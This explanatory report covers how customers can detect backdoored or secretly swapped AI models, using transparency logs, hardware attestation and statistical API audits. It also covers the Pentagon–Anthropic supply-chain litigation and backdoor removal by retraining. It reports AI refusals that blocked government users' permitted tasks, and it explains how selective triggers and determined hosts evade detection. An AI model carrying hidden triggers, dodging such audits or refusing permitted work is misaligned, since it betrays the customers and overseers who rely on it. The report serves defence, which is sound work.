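The Australian Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance with US and other allied agencies in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The guidance includes most of the measures above, but not lineage tests. It divides model poisoning into attacks that reduce a model's general performance, attacks that add bias or affect certain categories of data, and backdoors. None of these types depends on who receives the model. The table applies the main recommendations to the two designs of targeted compromise.

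| Measure | Targeted delivery | Targeted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Strong, if the customer gets the reference by a separate route | No help if the publisher signed the backdoored model |
| Register of approved versions | Exposes later swaps and unapproved updates | No help if the approved version has the backdoor |
| Reproducible builds | Expose tampering during compression or packaging | Little help unless someone can repeat the training |
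| Repeated performance tests | Reveal obvious damage to the customer's copy | Some help, if the tests use the customer's own work |
| Comparing separately trained models | Some help | Some help |
| Pruning, compressing or fine-tuning the model | May weaken the tampering | May weaken the backdoor |
| Bills of materials | Little help without file hashes | Help to find affected systems after a discovery |
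| Safer file formats | Block hidden program code, not altered weights | No help with a backdoor in the weights |

The agencies warn that hashes and signatures verify data only against what its source published, so they don't reveal earlier changes. The agencies recommend the same methods for models, where the same limit applies. In the hospital's case, the source is the volunteer, so these checks wouldn't reveal changes made before the volunteer published the model.

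The hospital could keep a register of approved versions with very little effort. After testing the compressed model, its staff would record the hash of every file and check those hashes each time the server loads the model. This would show if an intruder had replaced a file a month later. The register needs protection too, because someone who can change both the model and the recorded hashes can make them match.

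Comparing separately trained models is one of the few recommendations that could help with both designs. The guidance describes training several models on different data, so that a compromised one gives noticeably different answers. The hospital could instead run some of its letters through two existing models from unrelated developers and have a clinician examine the disagreements. If something in the letters activated a backdoor in one model, the other would probably not have the same backdoor. But uncompromised models also disagree, so the clinician would have to spend time on many harmless differences.

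The guidance also covers problems that have little to do with targeted tampering, such as low-quality data, private information leaking from a model, and inputs designed to evade a spam filter.

If the hospital rented its model from a host, it would have no model file to hash, compress or compare. The agencies suggest customers negotiate audit rights in their contracts. The hospital could use those rights to ask for the host's records of which model version handled its requests, but it would still rely on the host to keep those records honestly.

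## How can a customer check that it has the same model as everyone else?

A valid signature doesn't prove that other customers have the same file. Suppose a hospital uses a model that a volunteer compresses and signs. Its signature check would accept a copy altered just for the hospital, whether the volunteer signed it willingly, signed it under government pressure, or had their account taken over by an intruder who signed it. The hospital would have to compare its file's hash with another customer's to notice the difference, but most customers don't know who else has the file. Participants in federated learning can make the same comparison when they suspect that the server is sending them different models.

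A public log of releases lets a customer check its copy without finding another customer to compare with. The publisher enters the hash of every release in the log, and each customer's software refuses any file whose hash isn't there. If an attacker leaves the hospital's special copy out of the log, the hospital's software rejects it, and if the attacker enters it, everybody can see that there is a second file for the same version.

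### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public, append-only list in which outsiders can detect a secret entry or a later change. The best-known logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* explains that such a log doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but lets the website's owner discover it. It adds that the same mechanism could record any kind of data. The programming language Go uses a log for the hashes of its code packages, and Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an attacker can't hide the entry for a malicious version. Sigstore has a public log of signatures called Rekor.

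The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. Suppose the log lists eight releases of a model. The operator hashes each release to get eight values, *h*₁ to *h*₈, then hashes neighbouring pairs to get four values (*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈), then two (*h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈), and finally one, the root. The operator signs and publishes the root, which would change if anyone altered any release.

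Suppose the hospital has release 6. It computes *h*₆ from its own file, and the log supplies *h*₅, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₂₃₄. Writing H for the hash function, the hospital then calculates

*h*₅₆ = H(*h*₅, *h*₆)

*h*₅₆₇₈ = H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)

root = H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈).

If the result matches the published root, the hospital's file is in the log. To make a different file pass this check, an attacker would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

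Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of releases the log can hold. Three hashes are enough for eight releases, and 20 are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A hash is normally 32 bytes, so a proof for about a million releases takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

The log's operator must also prove that nobody has rewritten older entries. Suppose the hospital saved the root, H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆), when the log had six releases. The log now has eight, and the operator supplies *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The hospital recomputes the old root from *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆, and the new root from all three values. If the operator had altered or deleted release 3, *h*₁₂₃₄ would be different and the recomputed old root would not match the saved one. For a million releases, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

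### Witnesses and monitors

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, showing the hospital one that includes the special copy and everyone else one that doesn't. Each version would pass both checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their standard and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Newer logs address this problem with witnesses, independent organisations that record the last root they saw. A witness signs a new root only after checking that the new list extends the old one. The specification *tlog cosignature* describes how customers can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum, before they trust a proof.

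A larger quorum makes it harder for an attacker to show customers different lists. Suppose customers accept a root only if *N* of *M* witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need 2*N* signatures, so at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, the attacker has to corrupt at least four. With a quorum of five, the attacker could show one list to five honest witnesses and another list to the other five, without corrupting any of them. The hospital also has to rely on the same witnesses as the people who read the log, because otherwise they could see different lists.

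Monitors read the log for signs of malice. Witnesses don't examine the entries, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* points out. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget monitoring because they believe the log is already verified. If an intruder signed the hospital's special copy, the volunteer could spot an entry they hadn't made. If the volunteer was the attacker, an outsider would have to notice it. This is easy when the log allows only one file per version, but much harder when the volunteer labels the special copy as a minor update. If the entry contains only a hash, monitors can't inspect the file unless the volunteer publishes it too. The hospital could protect itself further by waiting a week or two before installing a release and checking that other people are using it.

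These tools are still developing. In Certificate Transparency, a browser can accept a signed promise that a certificate will appear in the log, and somebody has to check later that it did. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that users of newer logs check proof that the entry is in the log. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes a redesign of the Rekor log with witnessing built in, and *Rekor v2 GA* announces its general release. One of NVIDIA's tools already uses the new log by default, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. When Transparency.dev described Google's witnesses, only test versions were running and the production service was still in preparation.

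A customer who has fine-tuned a model on its own data can use the log only to check the base model.

### Singling nobody out

A customer who rents a model has no file to look up in a log, so the host has to prove what its servers are running, and it must not be able to send one customer to a different server. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing both attempt this on a large scale for consumers. Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries.

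Both services aim for non-targetability, which means that an attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* makes it a core requirement, and Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) uses the same term. According to VentureBeat's *Apple's PCC an ambitious attempt at AI privacy revolution*, an attacker targeting a user of Apple's service would need a broad attack that others could detect. Both companies pursue non-targetability through published software, hardware attestation and anonymous routing.

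Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, which Willison (2024) singles out as the most impressive part of the design. In October 2024 it also released tools that let researchers inspect a release, check that the log is consistent and run the release on a Mac (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024).

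Hardware attestation lets a user's device check that a server is running the published software. The server's processor has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the server's owner. The hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* explains that this lets others verify the identity and integrity of the protected area. The user's device sends its request only if the signed hash matches the public log, and encrypts the request so that no other machine can read it.

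Anonymous routing stops the host from choosing a server based on who is asking. A WhatsApp request passes through a relay run by another company, Fastly. A load balancer that doesn't know the user's identity then picks the server, and the app checks that server against a log kept by Cloudflare, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. An insider who wanted to give one person an altered model couldn't tell which request came from that person, so they would have to alter servers that handle everybody's requests, and the altered software would no longer match the log.

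Apple and Meta designed these systems to keep data private, not to guarantee trustworthy answers. The systems block a swapped model only if the hardware measures the model's weights as well as the program that runs them. Anonymous routing hides who sent a prompt but not its contents, so a company's name in the prompt could still trigger a backdoor in the published model.

Another gap is on the user's device, where the software that checks the server comes from Apple or Meta. A version of that software made for one user could skip the check. WhatsApp partly addresses this for people who use it in a browser. Cloudflare describes an extension, Code Verify, that compares the hash of the code running in the browser with a hash that Cloudflare holds.

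Business customers would be harder to protect in this way, because a host normally bills each request to an account. The host would need a way to confirm payment without learning which company sent the request.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using processors from NVIDIA and Intel and a security chip from Google. This suggests that a host can offer such guarantees without making its own chips, although it also means trusting more suppliers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions: an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during that summer's preview.

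### What reviewers found in Private Processing

Two security companies examined WhatsApp's system before Meta launched it. NCC Group (2025) reported 21 findings. One was that the software managing the protected machines could have given them extra network connections, through which private data might escape. NCC Group also said that the AMD and NVIDIA technologies the system relies on are fairly new and have "imperfect track records", and that fully verifiable transparency would require Meta to make every file open-source and include it in the attestation.

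The second review found several flaws that broke WhatsApp's privacy model, and Meta has since patched them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". For example, an attacker could compromise a protected machine through its environment variables, settings a program receives when it starts. The full report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists other weaknesses that could help someone attack a chosen user.

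| Weakness | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Outsiders couldn't reproduce the software images | Reviewers can't confirm that an image came from the code they read |
| Log entries didn't expire | An attacker might run an old version with a known flaw |
| Attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own machines | An attacker might use a genuine chip in a machine under their control |
| Servers loaded models from pickle files | This format can carry program code as well as weights |

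Cloudflare manages the log, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. Unless independent witnesses also sign it, users have to trust Cloudflare to show everyone the same list.

### Comparing answers from an API

If a host offers no attestation, the customer can only study the model's answers. Hosts may switch models simply to save money, since a smaller or more compressed one costs less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested services from unofficial resellers, and about 45.8 per cent failed an identity check, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026). One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

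Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a standard statistical question: do two sets of answers come from the same source? They collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and as many from the genuine weights. They then measured how similar the answers were by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token. The test statistic is

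*D* = (similarity within the genuine set) + (similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets).

Suppose two genuine answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers. If a genuine answer and one from the service also match at 12 on average, then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0 and the models look the same. If they match at only 9, *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The customer then has to work out how often identical models would produce a *D* of 6 or more by chance.

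With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published Llama weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Few customers ask the same question ten times, so a host could recognise such a test and give the tester the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending 100 ordinary prompts once each. They run the genuine model on their own machine, produce 100 answers to each prompt, and rank the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely. The method requires a trusted local copy of the model, so it works only for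 open-weight models.

Zhang and colleagues developed IRIS, a test that prompts a model for random numbers or strings. Models' answers to such prompts are not very random, and each model favours different ones. The test can detect a host that diverts only some requests to another model. For pairs of models that were easy to tell apart, it typically needed about 8 requests when the host diverted 40 per cent of traffic, 16 at 20 per cent, 32 at 10 per cent and 64 at 5 per cent.

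Two other methods monitor a service for changes over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the text the model returns. They look for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

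| Method | Requests per test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test, Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Genuine weights | Median detection rate of 77.4%, with 5% false alarms |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Genuine weights | Detected 39–64% of 4-bit copies and 5–13% of 8-bit copies, averaged over all shares of diverted traffic |
| IRIS, Zhang and colleagues | 80 | Stored answers from known models | Detected 85% of cases with 30% of traffic diverted, with 1.7% false alarms |
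| Probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues | 10 | The service's earlier answers | Score of 0.92 |
| Tied prompts, Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | The service's earlier answers | Score of 0.90 |

The scores in the last two rows are the chance that the test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The rank test flags 8-bit copies, which are only lightly compressed, barely more often than it flags unchanged models. The IRIS figure leaves out 54 of 272 model pairs, mostly close relatives, that were too similar to separate reliably. This matters for targeted compromise because an altered copy is a very close relative of the original.

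These methods are most useful against a host that picks out one customer by its account, because such a host sends all of that account's requests, including the tests, to the altered model. As the nearest equivalent to comparing hashes, the customer could send the same prompts from its normal account and from one that nobody connects with it, then compare the answers.

Both accounts should be with the same host, because the same model often behaves differently on different honest hosts. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open-weight model, because of differences in compression and in how their servers carry out calculations. Hosts also change models without saying so. Probability tracking found 37 suspected changes across 189 services in just over four months. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied to questions about the changes but wouldn't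 give details. The tied prompts revealed changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. Together AI had announced one of these in its public changelog, saying it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to another. A warning is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but it is a reason to ask the host what changed.

### Why a rare backdoor passes

Rare diversions are hard to detect for the same reason as rare triggers. Even a customer who can recognise every diverted answer may need to send many requests before receiving one. By a formula from Zhang and colleagues, a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion requires 60 requests if the host diverts one in 20, and about 300,000 if it diverts one in 100,000.

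Even that is too optimistic for a backdoor, because the formula assumes that the host diverts requests at random. A backdoor responds to what a prompt says. Zhu and colleagues describe this more general case with a function, *r*(*x*), that gives the chance of an altered answer to prompt *x*:

service's answers = (1 − *r*(*x*)) × genuine answers + *r*(*x*) × altered answers.

For a perfectly selective backdoor, *r*(*x*) is zero whenever the trigger is absent. A request for random digits doesn't mention a ministry or contain its files, so the answer comes from the same distribution as a clean model's, and sending more such requests doesn't help detect the backdoor. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the equality test doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts the tester used.

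A real backdoor rarely changes only the model's answers to prompts that contain the trigger. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. Their test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the code. The two methods that monitor for changes are more sensitive, and both could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. If someone adds a backdoor to a running service by ordinary fine-tuning, the customer might therefore detect the change without ever encountering the trigger.

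An attacker can make a smaller change by training a LoRA adapter instead of the full model. After one training step, an adapter altered a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning did, and Chauvin and colleagues found adapters much harder to detect. The Microsoft attack that rewrote fewer than ten nearly inactive neurons might be even harder to detect. Neither team that developed the change monitors tested them on a model with a backdoor. The monitors also need an unaltered model to compare against, so they would not detect the tampering if the host had served the altered model from the first day.

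A determined host can also evade these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that randomly diverting some requests to another model greatly weakens statistical tests, and concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined adversary in every setting. Newer tests handle random diversion better, but Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes trusted hardware as the strongest option, provided customers can verify both the software and the weights.

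A host could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, much like a hash, and attach a proof that those weights produced a given answer. If the commitment was in a public log, customers could check that they all had the same model without seeing its weights. The main obstacle is the computation needed to generate the proofs. Chauvin and colleagues mention a system that took several minutes to generate one for a model with 13 billion parameters. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a proof-based audit that aims to add little overhead and keep the supplier's weights secret.

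### When everyone has the backdoor

A log can expose a copy that differs from everyone else's, but not a backdoor that every customer has received. The public coding model that writes weaker code for one ministry would pass all of the ministry's checks. Its hash is in the log, the witnesses have all signed the same list, and the host's hardware correctly reports that it is running the published weights.

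The log would still help after somebody discovered the backdoor. Investigators could use its hashes to confirm which release they were examining, and check earlier releases to find where the behaviour began. The developer couldn't pass off a clean file as the original, since its hash wouldn't match the log entry. Investigators would need copies of the old files, however, because the log may hold only their hashes.

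## What if the supplier itself is suspected?

A supplier that tampers with its own model can pass the checks that would catch an intruder, because it holds the signing keys, writes the build records and knows which customer receives which file. Some customers may also get special versions for ordinary reasons, so a difference between one customer's file and everyone else's proves little. A public log would list the special version, but the supplier could say that the customer had asked for it.

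The supplier's records can still be evidence against it. If they show an unexplained extra stage of training for one customer's version, the customer should take that seriously, because the supplier had no reason to invent such a record. Records that favour the supplier are about as reliable as its own assurances.

In 2026 this problem reached the US courts, after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. No court found that Anthropic had tampered with Claude. The technical dispute was over whether Anthropic could tamper with it and whether the Pentagon would be able to detect the tampering.

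### A model built for one kind of customer

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that are deliberately different from the public version. For example, the public version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see.

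A customer could easily mistake an ordinary safeguard for hostile treatment, as an incident in 2025 shows. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought the limits were malicious.

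In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

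### What the government feared

The government's case relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model was a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the episode. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

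The government's stated technical concern changed during the litigation. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later omitted this claim and covered only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, and that real-time access to the deployed model was not the Pentagon's true concern.

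Government lawyers described the danger in similar terms at two hearings. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that one worried Anthropic "will manipulate the software" if it disliked what the Pentagon was doing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that another warned of restrictions built into the model that the government "isn't aware of". Such a restriction would be a targeted compromise because Anthropic would have hidden it from the customer it affected, unlike the two bans in the contract, which Anthropic had disclosed.

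Anthropic replied that it cannot see or control its models, or shut them down, once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them first (Axios' *Anthropic*). In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors but objected to the use of a law meant to counter sabotage by hostile actors.

### What the California court found

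On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims against one of the two designations. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The ruling also contains the most detailed public findings on what Anthropic could do to a deployed model:

- Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and can't see the prompts.
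- A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it for operations, with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
- The contract's limits on use are only contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

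These findings come mainly from written declarations by two Anthropic executives, which Lin accepted because the government offered nothing to contradict them. The declarations are weaker evidence than an independent inspection, but they are still good evidence about remote access. The Pentagon and its contractors run these networks, so they were well placed to find a connection back to Anthropic if one existed. They could not check how Anthropic trained the model in the same way.

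Lin also noted that the government had no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability, and that it did not claim to have found any wrongdoing in an audit of the Anthropic technology it already had. This is less reassuring than the finding on remote access, because tests rarely trigger a backdoor with a rare condition. The Pentagon's use of realistic prompts makes triggering one more likely. But suppose it ran 10,000 of these tests and saw nothing wrong. Even if testers recognised every bad answer, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 100,000 similar prompts a day, that would be up to 30 bad answers daily.

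A model that nobody can alter after delivery could still contain a trigger that someone planted beforehand. A trigger such as the year, which Anthropic used in its own Sleeper Agents experiment, works without any connection to the developer. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Claude contains such a trigger, but the absence of a kill switch doesn't rule one out.

Lin did not rule out a poisoned update. She thought many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, but Lin saw no reason in the record to expect sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that a deal was "very close". The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer Mythos model.

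The dispute over contract terms is poor evidence of sabotage, because a supplier that meant to hide restrictions in a model would do better to accept the customer's terms and keep quiet. The government itself argued that the risk would exist whatever its contractual rights, and by that argument Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing. However, a supplier with strong moral objections to some of its customer's work has a motive for sabotage that an indifferent supplier lacks, and a military buyer can reasonably take that into account before anything has gone wrong.

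### What the appeals court decided

The other designation rested on a 2018 law, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The two courts applied different definitions. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which Lin read as covering covert acts. The 2018 law also covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

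| Question | California ruling, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic interfere with a deployed model? | No, on undisputed evidence | Not decisive, because Anthropic shapes each new version |
| Could a new version bring unwanted changes? | In theory, but the Pentagon tests it and decides when to deploy it | Yes, and the Pentagon can't stay on an old version for ever |
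| Can open restrictions make a supplier a risk? | No, the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |

The majority's strongest technical point is its answer on the kill switch, that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The Pentagon can freeze a version it has tested, but better models keep appearing, and it has to decide again whether to trust each replacement. It can learn little from the 10,000 tests of the old version about what someone may have added to the new one.

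The majority was also concerned about open restrictions. According to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), it observed that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Whether a restriction is open or hidden is important to a defender looking for tampering, because the customer can read about an open restriction and test for it, though the difference may not matter to a commander whose software refuses an order.

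The judges also disagreed with Lin about how closely the Pentagon had to look before excluding a supplier. Lin found no sign that it had seriously considered milder measures, but the majority accepted that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, whereas an open refusal to permit certain uses is neither subversive nor deceptive. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words describe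 a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

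So neither the appeals ruling nor the California ruling establishes whether Claude was safe. Another customer can learn more from the facts in the California case than from either ruling.

### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees raised a similar suspicion about a whole country's suppliers, in a report on US companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. Companies choose these models because they perform well, cost little and are easy to adapt. The chairs consider relying on them a security risk and warn that removing them later could take years.

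These examples show dependence but don't show that anyone tampered with a model. Tests such as CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 provide the closest evidence that Chinese models work worse for some customers, but that study did not establish intent. Dependence is still a fair concern, because a company that finds a backdoor in a model it can't quickly replace has to keep using the model or stop work.

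The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to strengthen American open models. A ban by country is simple to state and doesn't require anyone to find a trigger, but it would exclude sound Chinese models and allow a tampered American one. The argument for a ban is that no test can completely rule out tampering, so a buyer has to consider who made the model and who could pressure them.

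The main argument against such a ban is that customers can inspect and freeze downloadable weights. Once a company has its own copy, the developer can't alter it, withdraw it or send that company a different one. The company can also keep adapting an old version, so it loses less by freezing the model than the Pentagon would with Claude.

Inspecting a model offers less protection than freezing it. Microsoft, for example, tested its backdoor scanner only on models far smaller than many popular open-weight ones. But freezing doesn't remove any backdoor the model already had when it was downloaded.

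The argument applies only to whoever holds the model file. A programmer who uses a coding tool through its maker's servers can't inspect the model running there, even if the toolmaker is using one whose weights are public.

### What each arrangement lets a customer verify

A customer can rent a model through a hosted API, download open weights, or have a sealed deployment, in which the supplier's model runs on a network the supplier can't reach. The Pentagon had a sealed deployment.

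| | Hosted API | Sealed deployment | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier change the model unseen? | Yes, at any time | Only by supplying a new version | No, once the customer has the file |
| Can it give one customer a special copy? | Yes, by account | Yes, perhaps at the customer's request | Yes, but comparing hashes would expose it |
| What can the customer examine? | Answers, plus attestation if offered | Answers, network traffic and usually the file's hash | Answers, weights and all other files |
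| Who can repeat a suspicious result? | Other users, if they get the same model | Other users of the same special version | Anyone with a large enough computer |
| Can the customer see the training data? | Rarely | Only by agreement | Only if the developer publishes it |

With a hosted API, the most useful evidence is a record of which model answered the customer's requests. Suppose a ministry gets worse answers from its own account than from an unconnected one. Server records showing that only the ministry's requests went to a different model would largely settle where the difference came from, and a message or work order explaining the switch could establish the intent. The supplier couldn't clear itself just by denying the switch. It would need attestation, a public log and anonymous routing together to show that it wasn't serving the ministry a special copy, and even these wouldn't rule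 out a backdoor in the model that everyone shares.

In a sealed deployment, the customer can find out for itself whether the supplier is interfering remotely. It can block all outside connections, check that the model still works, and compare the model file's hash each time the server loads it. If the hash never changes and nothing gets in or out, the supplier isn't altering the model. Remote interference was the fear the Pentagon raised first and later abandoned.

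A hidden change made before delivery is much harder to rule out. The customer could give the special version and the supplier's public version the same tasks and ask the supplier to explain any differences. Some would be innocent, such as a version for national security work refusing less often, but there would be no obvious reason for that version to write weaker code. An outside auditor could then examine the data and instructions that produced the special version. That stage of training normally uses far less data than pre-training, so the auditor might be able to read much of it.

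The supplier could still show the auditor a false set of data. This would be harder if it had deposited a hash of the real data with a third party at the time of training. The auditor could also repeat the last stage of training and check whether the result behaves like the delivered model. A clear mismatch would be strong grounds for suspicion. A match would support the supplier's account of that stage, but the base model could still have been tampered with.

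With open weights, the best evidence of a backdoor is a trigger that unrelated laboratories can reproduce on the same public file. The supplier then can't claim that the accuser had an unusual copy or that the service has since changed. Reproducing the trigger would establish what the model does, but not necessarily why. In all three arrangements, the supplier controls most of the evidence of intent.

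## What can be done with a model that cannot be cleared?

An organisation can check every signature on a model, test it on the organisation's own work, find nothing wrong and still not know whether it has a backdoor. The organisation may have to use the model anyway, since any replacement would raise the same doubt. It can try to remove any backdoor with further training, keep possible triggers out of the model's input, or limit the harm a bad answer could do.

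### Removing a backdoor by retraining

Training on clean data changes a model's weights, so it may erase a backdoor. Krčo and colleagues tried this on speech models backdoored to replace one actor's words with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after fine-tuning on three sets of clean recordings.

| Model and target | Before | Parliamentary speech | Celebrities, without the target | Celebrities, with the target |
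|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Training on any clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper, but for Qwen, only recordings that included the target's own voice removed it completely for both actors. This is encouraging for an organisation that fears being a target, because it can train on correct examples of its own voices, names and files without knowing which of them is the trigger. But two actors are a very small sample, and the method wouldn't cover a phrase that an attacker plants later.

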